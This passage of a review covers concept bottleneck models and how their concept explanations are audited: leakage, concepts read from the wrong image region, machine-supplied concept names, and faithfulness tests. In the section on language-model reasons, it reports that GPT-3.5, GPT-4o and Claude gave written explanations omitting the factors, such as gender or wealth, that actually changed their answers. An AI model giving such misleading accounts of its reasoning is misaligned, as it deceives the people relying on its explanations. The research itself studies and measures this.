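In the cat and dog example, a user looks at a photograph of a cat, sees "fur: 0.6" and confirms that the animal has fur. The software sets the score to 1, which is above the 0.75 threshold, so the model's answer changes from "cat", which was correct, to "dog". The user was right about the fur, but her correction erased the difference between 0.6 and 0.9 that the model used to tell cats from dogs. If she did this for every photograph, accuracy would fall from 100% to 50%.

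Havasi and colleagues measured the effect using the standard bird photographs and a set of hospital records, where a model predicts a warning score from concepts such as "severe fever". The table gives the models' accuracies without interventions. In the concept columns, a case counts as correct only if the model gets all 112 concepts right for a bird, or all 22 for a patient.

| Model | All bird concepts | Bird species | All patient concepts | Warning score |
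|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 38.7% | 45.9% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% | 38.7% | 47.6% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% | 35.6% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% | 32.1% | 47.9% |
| Yes-or-no | 68.0% | 79.5% | 38.7% | 46.6% |
| Yes-or-no, concepts predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% | 41.0% | 48.5% |

The joint model with λ = 0.01 named the species correctly for 82.1% of the birds, but it almost never got a bird's whole list of concepts right. An average error per concept, such as the roughly 3% in Koh and colleagues' models, doesn't show this difference. Leakage doesn't explain every gap in the table. The soft independent model got the full list right only 48.1% of the time, although its encoder was trained without labels and its label predictor without soft scores. Havasi and colleagues also trained the yes-or-no model on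 the birds for 150 passes through the data and the soft ones for 60, which may explain much of its lead in concept accuracy.

The interventions give clearer evidence. As Havasi and colleagues replaced more scores with true values, the soft sequential and joint models performed worse, and they still made mistakes when every concept was correct. The soft independent model and both yes-or-no models improved. Koh and colleagues also found large gains from correcting a jointly trained model on the knee X-rays. The harm depends on how much the label predictor relies on the exact values that a correction replaces.

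The last row of the table shows Havasi and colleagues' method for handling correlated concepts. The encoder predicts concepts one at a time, using its earlier predictions, so after predicting fur it can rule out scales. The model nearly matched the best soft model at predicting species without passing on any soft scores. On the hospital data, each training pass took about seven times as long.

### Measuring leakage

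To estimate leakage from the formula, Makonnen and colleagues train two extra classifiers to predict the label. One receives only the true concepts, and the other also receives the model's scores. The estimated leakage is how much the scores reduce the average logarithmic loss. They tested this on artificial data in which they set the leakage at 30 different levels. The estimates mostly rose and fell with the leakage they had set, but they depended on the type of classifier. Random forests often gave negative values, although an amount of information cannot be negative. In a small test with jointly trained CBMs, leakage fell as λ rose, as the calculation for the cats and dogs would suggest. Makonnen and colleagues left tests on real data to future work.

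The formula also cannot detect leakage in the bird experiments. In that data set each species has its own list of concepts, so the full list of true concepts identifies the species. H(y\* | c\*) is therefore zero, and so is the leakage it measures, whatever the encoder does. Yet corrections harmed the bird models that Havasi and colleagues trained. The label predictor receives imperfect scores instead of the true concepts, and extra information in one score can make up for mistakes in another.

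Measures for single concepts avoid this problem. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) distinguish label leakage, where a concept's score carries more information about the label than the true concept does, from leakage between concepts, where the score carries more information about another concept than the true concept does. A yes-or-no concept can supply at most one bit about a bird's species, so a "striped chest" score that supplies two bits must carry information about something besides stripes. Single-concept measures are also closer to what a user needs to know, since people read an explanation one concept at a time.

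### Concepts read from the wrong part of the image

None of these measures shows which part of the image a score comes from. In the ruler case, if a ruler adds no information about melanoma beyond what a ragged border already provides, the "irregular border" score can measure rulers without leaking any label information. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* therefore treats a concept's dependence on the right image region as related to leakage but separate from it.

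The early evidence came from heat maps. Besides the "leg color" maps that missed the leg, Margeloiu and colleagues found that the score for "wing pattern" responded to the entire bird. This was also true of independently trained models, so keeping the labels away from the encoder did not prevent it. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* reports that models can score a part of the bird, such as a bill shorter than the head, without needing visual input from that part. Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that existing heat map methods might be unsuited to CBMs. But the experiments mentioned earlier, in which models kept predicting concepts that the researchers had masked, support the same conclusion.

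The bird annotations probably explain part of this, because every photograph of a species has the same ones, even when some of the features are not visible. An encoder trained on them does well if it recognises a raven from any cue and then predicts the features listed for ravens. Checking the wings before predicting "black wings" would lower its score, since some photographs do not show them. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) therefore warns against assuming that CBMs cannot use the right region until researchers have tested them on individually annotated images. The knee X-rays are annotated individually. This would not help with the ruler, though, because a model can use it to predict a ragged border even when every label is correct.

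### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary, although most researchers have treated it as a defect to remove. Annotation is expensive, and nobody can list in advance every property that might matter for diagnosing a disease or identifying a species. A model that uses only an incomplete list of concepts must ignore useful evidence in the image. Few people would accept a much less accurate system to get an explanation free of leakage, especially since that explanation would still omit the unlisted concepts.

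The proposal is to control leakage rather than eliminate it. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if each concept's internal representation consists of a part a, which an intervention changes, and a residual r, which it leaves alone, and if two conditions hold:

- Sufficiency: I(y\*; r | c\*) ≈ I(y\*; x | c\*), where r covers the residuals of all the concepts. Together they preserve everything in the image x that bears on the label and that the true concepts leave out.
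- Localisation: given the rest of the representation, the part a of a concept adds as much information about the label as the true concept adds to the other true concepts.

The scores of 0.6 and 0.9 are not benign in this sense, because each score encodes both the fur and the species, and correcting it overwrites both. To encourage the benign kind, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss that penalises wrong labels after all concepts have been set to their true values. The label predictor must then work with corrected concepts, and any other information it uses must come through a route that corrections do not overwrite.

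The main test used the bird data with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A model restricted to those concepts identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time, while a model that also had 500 unnamed values and the new loss term reached 73.3%. The second model's concept scores were almost as accurate, with an AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%, and it performed better across the whole range of interventions. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two restricted models trained from different random starting points. Without the new loss term, the overlap fell to 2.0.

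This shows that leakage does not always ruin interventions and that the extra information need not distort the named scores. If the "striped chest" score is equally accurate in the leaky and restricted models, a user has no more reason to doubt it in the leaky one.

A concept explanation also implies that the listed concepts lie behind the prediction. The leaky model was right on about 26 more photographs in every hundred than the restricted model, which had only the 22 concepts. The restricted model therefore gave the wrong species for at least a third of the photographs that the leaky model got right. Some of the 500 unnamed values presumably made the difference, and the explanation leaves them out. The comparison of weights cannot show whether the listed concepts were responsible, because hundreds of small contributions can outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga assessed interpretability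 with such proxy measures, not by asking what users conclude from the explanations. He replies that a partial explanation is still useful and that experts often give partial reasons too.

That is reasonable if users know roughly how much the explanation leaves out. In a skin-lesion classifier of this kind, "irregular border" could be an excellent border detector while one of the unnamed values responds to rulers. The doctor would see an accurate concept and could correct it with sensible results, but would not learn that the ruler had changed the diagnosis. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general.

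Havasi and colleagues' earlier design gives users more information. It also passes unnamed information through a separate channel, but it can compute the label with or without that channel, so a doctor could check whether the named concepts alone give the same diagnosis. They also estimate a completeness score, I(y\*; c\*) / I(y\*; c\*, x), which is the share of the available label information that the named concepts contain. A value near 1 means that the named concepts could in principle account for the label. The bird data, where the value is 1, show that a high value does not guarantee that each score measures the concept it is named after.

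## Names and reasons supplied from outside the model

Shortcuts and leakage can occur even when people have labelled every concept in the training images. Most tasks have no such labels, so developers often have another AI system label the images, or they train a model first and name its internal concepts afterwards. Chatbots give their reasons in ordinary prose, with no list of concept scores behind them. In all these cases, the words come from something other than the computation they describe.

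### Concept labels from another AI system

A vision-language model, a network trained on images together with text, can estimate how well a description fits an image. To build a CBM without human annotators, developers run such a model over the training images with a list of concept descriptions, then train the concept encoder on the labels it produces. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from three of these models with reference labels. CLIP measures the similarity between an image and a phrase, and the researchers fitted a small classifier for each concept to convert that measurement into a yes or no. Grounding DINO searches the image for the described object and draws a box around it. LLaVa answers written questions, such as whether the image contains a person with a moustache.

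The table gives each annotator's precision (the share of its "present" verdicts that match the reference labels), then its recall (the share of present concepts that it found).

| Annotator | Synthetic shapes (42 concepts) | Faces (39 concepts) | Birds (112 concepts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
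| LLaVa | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO was excellent on birds and poor on everything else, so a good result on one data set is weak evidence of a good result on another. All three annotators did worst on the shapes, even though the concepts there are as simple as "red wall" and "cube shaped object". Debole and colleagues suspect that this happened because the computer-generated scenes were too unlike the annotators' training images, rather than because the annotators had never learned colours and shapes.

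LLaVa's figures need extra caution because every question began by stating the image's class. For a bird, the prompt named the species, so LLaVa could answer from general knowledge of it without using the photograph. For a face, the prompt gave the person's gender, which the finished CBM also had to predict.

The researchers then trained CBMs on these labels. Each cell below gives the F1 score for the final label, followed by the average AUC for the concepts.

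| Source of concept labels | Synthetic shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| CLIP (label-free CBM) | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| CLIP (LaBo) | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |
| LLaVa | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |

AUCs below 0.5 would mean that the scores rank images backwards, which is hard to believe of so many models, so the comparison between rows is more informative than the absolute values. On the faces, every model predicted gender almost perfectly, however good or bad its concepts were, and the label-free CBM even beat the model trained on reference labels. On the birds, the label-free CBM had a better label score than the model trained with Grounding DINO (0.68 against 0.60) but far worse concepts.

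To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues ranked the concepts by how strongly their true values correlated with the label. They then added the concepts one by one, starting with the least relevant, and checked how much better the learned scores predicted the label than the true values did. The resulting measure runs from 0 (no advantage) to 1. On the faces it was 0.41 with reference labels, 0.92 with Grounding DINO and 0.99 with LLaVa, as one would expect if the gender in the prompt had influenced LLaVa's answers. But machine labels don't always increase leakage. On the birds, no machine-labelled model exceeded 0.02, while the model with reference labels had 0.10.

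The annotators in these tests are small by current standards. Larger ones might well label better, but they cost more to run over a whole training set.

Developers can also ask a language model which concepts to use. Debole and colleagues avoided this so that all their models had the same concepts, but they list some that earlier projects used for birds, including "a Mohs hardness of 10", "a trackpad or mouse" and "a loud, harsh cry". A photograph has no sound, so a high score for the cry has to come from something visible, perhaps the general look of the species that make it. The earlier projects' lists ranged from 370 to at least 2,000 concepts, and their models identified birds more accurately than the same designs did with the standard 112. Debole and colleagues suspect that a longer list carries more information about the label even if the concepts mean nothing, which fits Mahinpei and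 colleagues' results with random concepts. Names can also change after labelling, as in Bogani and colleagues' sparrow model, which displays names that differ from its training labels.

### Concept vectors and the probe dataset

To explain a trained model, an analyst can run it on a probe dataset, which is a separate collection of images in which people have marked concepts. The analyst then looks for statistical links between those marks and the model's internal activity or answers. The explanation can only use concepts that the probe dataset contains, and it also reflects which things happen to appear together in those images.

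Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much the probe dataset affects an explanation by explaining the same scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. One method they used predicts the classifier's answer from the concepts marked in each image and reports the concepts with the largest weights. For "hockey arena", the ADE20k explanation listed a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard, while the Pascal explanation listed a plaything and a road. For "corn field", the ADE20k explanation listed field, plant, sky and streetlight, while the Pascal explanation listed tire, sky, dog, water and signboard.

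A second method, NetDissect, names individual neurons after the concepts that activate them most. It gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names on the two datasets, such as "pool table" and "horse" for the same neuron. The name from one dataset usually scored below NetDissect's own threshold on the other, so the differences are probably not just due to neurons responding to several things.

They also fitted concept vectors, the directions that TCAV uses, for 32 concepts. The vectors separated images with and without the concept well, with average AUCs of 92% on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal. But the ADE20k and Pascal vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. A similarity of 1 is not a realistic standard, because repeated fits of the same skin-lesion concept to the same network averaged only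 about 0.3 to 0.4 in Nicolson (2024), *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*. The renamed neurons are therefore clearer evidence than the low similarity that the dataset shapes the explanation.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the model's training data, but this may not be enough, because a concept's vector also depends on the images chosen to show the concept's absence. Nicolson showed this dependence in an analysis modelled on Yan and colleagues' work on skin cancer, using public data and a network that separated melanomas from benign lesions with an AUC of 0.91. The concepts were clinical signs, such as irregular streaks, and three possible confounders (rulers, dark corners and dark borders).

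Analysts usually take random images as the negative examples. For the clinical signs, classifiers trained this way were only 50% to 65% accurate, probably because many of the random lesions had the sign too. Nicolson then used images that experts had marked as lacking the sign, which raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%. For confounders such as rulers, accuracy was 80% to 90%. The classifiers could therefore detect rulers from the network's activations more accurately than they could detect clinical signs, although that alone does not mean the network used rulers for its diagnoses.

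The more accurate clinical vectors had a different fault. The vectors for regular and irregular vascular structures should have pointed in different directions, but each was more similar to the other than to any other concept's vector. Nicolson had fitted both against images without vascular structures, so they may mostly have measured whether any were present.

Even so, the explanations looked right with both sets of negative examples. For many of the signs they agreed across the network's layers, and they linked irregular signs to melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson nevertheless concludes that neither set of clinical vectors can give meaningful results. The ruler vectors were accurate but produced contradictory results. In one layer a ruler appeared to make a melanoma diagnosis more likely, and in another less likely. The accuracy of the two vectors differed by less than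 one percentage point, so there was no good reason to trust one over the other.

Concepts that occur together cause another kind of error. Nicolson trained a network on artificial images in which triangles were the only red shapes, then asked which concepts mattered for the class "striped triangles". TCAV gave high scores to stripes and triangles, but also to red. The network recognised all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably wasn't relying on colour. Instead, the vector for "red" pointed partly towards "triangle". A vector for "irregular border" could point towards rulers in the same way if the two usually appear together.

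*Explaining Explainability* (2024), a paper on the same analysis, recommends fitting vectors in several layers, checking whether related concepts are as similar as expected, and mapping which parts of the image each vector is sensitive to. In the melanoma example, the similarity check exposed the faulty vascular vectors, which an analyst looking only at accuracy would have preferred.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether a model would learn the concepts in an explanation before the class they explain. Explaining "bathroom" in terms of toilets and bathtubs suggests that the model recognises those objects and infers the room from them. This is less plausible if toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms. The researchers compared the two using average precision, adjusted for how common each item is. The scene class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five main concepts in its explanation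 ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". Across the whole collection, the median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. The comparison favours the scenes somewhat, because the classifier's developers had trained an entire network to recognise them, whereas the researchers trained only a linear layer for each concept. But it still suggests that a bathtub may appear in the explanation because bathrooms contain bathtubs, whether or not the model detects them.

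The length of these explanations is also a problem, because some methods use more than a thousand concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people recruited online to mark which concepts appeared in an image and then guess which of four classes the model had chosen. A comparison group saw example images of each class instead.

| Explanation | Present concepts recognised | Model's answer predicted | Median time per image |
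|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

The researchers recommend a limit of 32 concepts, mainly because 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. Participants' performance shows no threshold at 32. Recognition had already dropped at 16, and the longer lists did not help participants predict the model's answer.

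### Names given to learned features

Another approach lets the model learn its own internal quantities and names them after training. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) built text classifiers this way for emotions, news topics and toxic comments. As in a CBM, the prediction depends on a layer of learned quantities, but these have no names during training. Afterwards, a program collects the phrases and examples that activate each quantity most strongly. A language model proposes a name based on this evidence, and a further step checks the name.

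Ranjbar and colleagues then audited 100 names from each classifier. An automated auditor received the name, phrases that activated the quantity, phrases that pushed it in the opposite direction and some examples, but no information about the classifier's labels. It rated from 1 to 5 how well the evidence supported the name, how coherent the evidence was and how specific the name was. A name passed the strict test if it scored at least 4 for support, 4 for coherence and 3 for specificity in at least two of three separate audits. Of the 300 names, 65% passed the strict test and 71.3% passed a looser one.

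Some of the names would badly mislead a reader. The news classifier had a quantity named "Politics" whose strongest evidence included "knee", "Champions League" and "Manchester United". Another, named "Oil", also responded to stories about welfare protests and an airport collapse. In the emotion classifier, expressions of welcome, support and congratulation activated a quantity named "Rock Beats", a name taken from phrases that pushed it in the opposite direction.

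The pass rate may also be too high. No people took part in the audit, and the separate audits agreed only moderately on the toxicity names. The auditor judged each name by the strongest evidence, the same kind of evidence used to produce it. A quantity named "Apology" could pass and still respond to many unrelated sentences that the auditor never saw.

Ranjbar and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers use these quantities. In the emotion classifier, removing the ten quantities that most supported a prediction lowered its probability by 0.28 on average, while removing ten at random lowered it by 0.001. Like an intervention on a CBM, this test shows that the prediction depends on the quantities, but it doesn't show that their names are right. Ranjbar and colleagues call the names descriptions of evidence, not ground truth.

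Researchers who study large language models name features in much the same way. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. Debole and colleagues describe CBMs for images that also take their concepts from sparse autoencoders and use CLIP to name them.

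Since an autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, language models usually both name the features and check the names. In a common test called fuzzing, a language model reads the text that activates a feature and writes a description. It then reads passages with certain words marked and judges, from the description, whether the marks show where the feature was active. A high score means the description predicts the feature's activity.

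Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to language models that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of similar size, then trained autoencoders on the activations. For the largest model, the scores from the random and trained versions overlapped. As a control, they gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, which brought the scores close to chance. The scores of the trained and random versions differed more in the smallest models, so the test can sometimes distinguish them.

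The names from the random networks could still be accurate. Many of their features responded to only one or a few particular words, so a description such as "the word 'bank'" would be correct. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a pattern. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The fuzzing score does not measure this difference. It can show that a name describes when a feature is active, but not that the model learned the concept or uses it.

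*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the language model intact and made part of the autoencoder random. In one version, the direction assigned to each feature was random and stayed fixed during training. In another, it could move only slightly from its random starting point. In a third, the patterns that activate each feature were random. These versions scored about as well as a fully trained autoencoder: 0.87 against 0.90 for the quality of their descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit the model's behaviour. An autoencoder can therefore score well without having learned the directions that are supposed to represent concepts. The scores don't show that training is useless, because the other parts of each autoencoder could still adapt.

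Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, most of them rare, and trained four types of autoencoder to find those features. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common, and the best recovered 43%. If real models behave similarly, the missing features would include rare concepts that an explanation might most need to mention, such as an unusual sign of disease.

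### Reasons written by a language model

A chatbot's explanation of its answer supplies both the concepts and their apparent importance. The scores listed by a concept bottleneck model (CBM) at least determine its label, but a chatbot's written reasons need not match what produced its answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, found that the faithfulness of such explanations varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation, and advised against trusting them in general.

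*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test that identifies which concepts an explanation misrepresents. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often cited skills and age but never gender.

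The full procedure has four steps:

1. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and suggests other values for each.
2. It rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed and everything else the same.
3. The tested model answers the original and each edited version 50 times, with an explanation every time.
4. The researchers compare how much each concept affects the answers with how often the explanations present it as a reason.

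For a question x and a concept C, the two quantities are

CE(x, C) = average of D(P(Y | x′) ‖ P(Y | x)) over the edited questions x′,

EE(x, C) = average probability, over x and all x′, that the explanation presents C as a reason.

P(Y | x) is the distribution of the model's answers. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. In the nursing example, swapping the genders changes the distribution from 26% and 74% to 70% and 30%. Gender therefore has an effect of about 0.42, but its EE is 0. The faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across all the concepts in the question. It is 1 if the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects, and negative if they tend to cite the concepts with the smallest effects. Estimates from 50 answers are noisy, so Matton and colleagues fit a statistical model to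 all the questions together, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

Matton and colleagues first used 30 questions designed to reveal social bias. In one, a low-income man asks for help with measurements at a bake sale while a rich man checks the oven, and the question is which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered, reasonably, that this could not be determined, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, it often chose the man who asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. The men's wealth had an effect of 0.64 but appeared in none of the explanations. Their actions had an effect of 0.03 and appeared in all of them, so the stated reason was not what produced the answer. The researchers attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid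 judgements about social groups.

GPT-3.5 had the highest average score on these questions, 0.75, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. But its explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, so a model with a higher score does not necessarily make less harmful omissions.

The medical test used 30 exam questions that describe a patient and ask about diagnosis or treatment. The researchers only removed information from these questions, because a small change to a test result could have medical consequences that are hard to judge. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. These scores are very uncertain, since the 90% interval for Claude runs from 0.01 to 0.59 and the intervals for all three models overlap.

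One question concerns a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists that she is fat and refuses both fluids and meals. The model has to choose the best long-term treatment. For Claude, the test gave these results:

| Information removed | Effect on the answers | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 96% |
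| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 100% |

A doctor would find an explanation based on the vital signs and the refusal of treatment plausible, but she would not learn from it that the answer depended more on the statement that the patient was alert and oriented. GPT-4o also scored poorly on this question, but the effects reported for it were all 0.04 or less. When no single piece of information changes the answer much, the correlation depends on tiny differences and is weak evidence about the explanation.

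Overlapping evidence is a more general problem. If two symptoms each suffice for a diagnosis, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so an explanation that cites them would look unfaithful even if the model used both. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when concepts are correlated and suggest changing several at once. The language model that edits the questions also sometimes makes mistakes. These problems affect the overall scores more than a case like the nursing example, where a single clean edit reversed the model's preference.

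The three models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show how faithful current models are. But the test needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so a hospital or company could run it on the system it uses, with questions from its own work.

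## What an audit shows and how much confidence it justifies

An audit tests a finished model on cases where the auditor knows the right answer or controls what changes. An auditor can measure four things about a named concept, but each measurement can fail to detect a degenerate concept. The table uses the ruler case and its "irregular border" score.

| What the auditor measures | How a faulty score can pass |
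|---|---|
| Agreement with independent concept labels | It tracks rulers, and the test photographs come from the clinic that puts rulers beside ragged moles. |
| Response to edited images | It tracks the size of the mole, which also changes when the auditor covers the border. |
| Effect of interventions | It can track anything, because the auditor overwrites it before the label predictor runs. |
| Stability on shifted data | It tracks rulers, and the second clinic uses them in the same way. |

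### Agreement with labels

Precision and recall are the simplest figures to obtain, but their reliability depends on how the labels were made. For the standard bird labels, crowdworkers marked the concepts in each photograph, and they often disagreed, for instance over whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were marked as having black wings, every crow was given that label.

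Giving every photograph of a species the same list of concepts removed noise, but it also lets an encoder score well by recognising the species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, measured how far these lists depart from the photographs. The crowdworkers' marks for individual photographs match the lists in about 82% of cases, and in only 84% of the cases where the crowdworkers were certain, so an encoder that followed those marks exactly would score about 82% against the lists. The researchers' CBMs, trained on the species lists, scored about 95%, which is high enough to suspect that they were recognising the species.

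When the same kind of CBM was trained and tested with the individual marks as labels, its concept accuracy was 80% but its AUC was only 64%, where guessing gives 50%. Crowdworkers' mistakes explain some of that drop, since only one person marked each photograph. An auditor therefore needs reliable labels that describe the individual case, and these are expensive.

### Response to edited images

Editing the image tests the encoder more directly. If the "tail colour" score depends on the tail, covering the tail should change it more than covering something else. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* reports that, for birds, covering an unrelated part with a black patch changed a CBM's concept scores almost as much as covering the named part (0.107 against 0.113 on average). The gap was wider in photographs of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls (0.095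 for an unrelated part against 0.144 for the named object).

Saralajew and colleagues blurred parts of the bird instead. They tested a concept embedding model (CEM), a variant of the CBM that gives the label predictor a whole vector for each concept. Blurring the named part lowered the concept's score by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring an unrelated part lowered it by about 0.031. Yet blurring the named part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, which a user could not have explained from the concept scores.

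This test can miss a fault when its results are averaged across concepts. The same researchers built a model that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels. Blurring the named part lowered its scores by 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, while blurring a random area lowered them by about 0.08, so the model seemed to pass. But the drop was 0.755 for parts of the head and only 0.135 for all other parts. The patch behind each score was near the right place in 80% of cases for head concepts and 18% for body concepts. The head is the best clue to the species, so the model could use it to predict wings and tails. Training on individual marks changed the patch figures to 59% and 46%, but the patches for tail and leg concepts were still almost always in the wrong place.

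A score that responds to the right part of an image may still measure the wrong property. Covering a mole's border also hides how large the mole is, so a score that tracks size would change just as a score that tracks the border would. A score can also change because a picture with a black patch looks unlike anything in the training data.

Searching for the most damaging edit has the opposite weakness, because it can fault a model for an error that never happens in use. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* found seven-layer networks that identified every concept correctly in artificial images of independently placed shapes, even though changes outside a concept's region could move its score by more than 0.9 out of 1. No camera would produce those changes, so they show what the network can react to, which may differ from what it relies on in ordinary pictures.

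### An audit of retinal concepts

Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptSMILE*, developed the editing test into a general procedure and tried it on photographs of the retina. They audited three concepts (lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc) in two systems. One was MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images. The other was Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that answered a fixed written prompt. The procedure has four steps:

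1. Record the system's response for each concept in the original image.
2. Divide the image into about seven regions and make 50 copies, each with a different combination of regions blacked out.
3. Run the system on every copy and record how far each response moves.
4. Fit a second model, made of decision trees, that predicts the movement from the missing regions, giving more weight to copies that still resemble the original.

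The auditor then calculates five measures:

- Attribution accuracy is how well the regions that matter most to the second model match the actual structure.
- Fidelity is how well the second model predicts the movements, expressed as R², where 1 is perfect.
- Faithfulness is the correlation between how much of a concept's evidence a copy lacks and how far the response moves.
- Stability is the overlap between the explanations before and after someone adds a date or a hospital logo to the image.
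- Consistency is how little the results vary when the auditor repeats the analysis on the same image.

Neither system was reliable on every concept. For the vision-language model, the faithfulness correlation for blood vessels was between 0.58 and 0.71 on all four data sets. For lesions it was between 0.18 and 0.45, and never statistically significant. MedSAM's explanations for the optic disc hardly changed when the researchers added a date (an overlap of 0.96 to 0.98), but its explanations for blood vessels changed a lot when they added a logo (0.25 to 0.43). A single reliability score for either system would have hidden these differences.

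The measures also need to be read together. The vision-language model's lesion explanations were almost perfectly stable when a date appeared (0.98 to 1.00), although their faithfulness was weak. A response that ignored the image would be perfectly stable and consistent. Fidelity, which averaged 0.85 for MedSAM and 0.51 for the vision-language model, has a similar limit because it measures how predictable a response is. A ruler detector labelled "irregular border" would respond very predictably when the region with the ruler was removed.

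The study used only 40 images, ten from each data set. Each blacked-out region covered roughly a seventh of the picture, far more than a small lesion would, so the test could not separate a lesion from its surroundings. Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that blacked-out regions are unrealistic, that their results do not prove causation and that no clinicians took part. They also hoped to include Google's Gemini, but the stream of altered images apparently triggered the provider's usage restrictions. Outside auditors of other commercial systems may have the same problem.

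### Interventions and shifted data

An intervention tests whether the label predictor uses a concept sensibly, and even that test needs a control. As a control, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) overwrote concept values with the model's own predictions, which adds no information. This left a CBM's accuracy unchanged, while true values raised it by 25.4 points. In a CEM, true values raised accuracy by 18 points, but the model's own predictions lowered it by 16.4 points. Overwriting a value therefore affected the CEM even when the new value matched its own prediction.

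*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a different control, which scrambles the match between concept names and internal values but keeps the number of concepts per image the same. If scrambled corrections helped as much as real ones, the names would be irrelevant, but in that test the benefit depended on the correct match. Auditors should also correct concepts a few at a time, because comparing only the start and the end can miss a drop in between. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), the accuracy of jointly trained CBMs with soft scores dipped partway through a series of corrections.

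A developer might prefer the model that corrections harm least, but Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, show why this can be a mistake. They measure loss, which is higher the less probability a model gives to the true answer. Harm is the average increase in loss from corrections that make a prediction worse, and gain is the average decrease from those that improve it, both taken over all corrections. So

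loss after correction = loss before correction + harm − gain.

If a model ignores every correction, corrections do no harm but bring no gain either. In breast ultrasound, where radiologists correct features such as a lesion's margin, a training method aimed at the worst corrections reduced harm, but it reduced gain by even more in all 21 comparisons. Harm also looks smaller when the uncorrected prediction is poor, because corrections have less room to make it worse. On the bird data, a training penalty on harmful corrections reduced harm for all 80 sets of concepts that Lai and colleagues tried. It also raised the loss for all 80, and almost all of the increase was present before any corrections.

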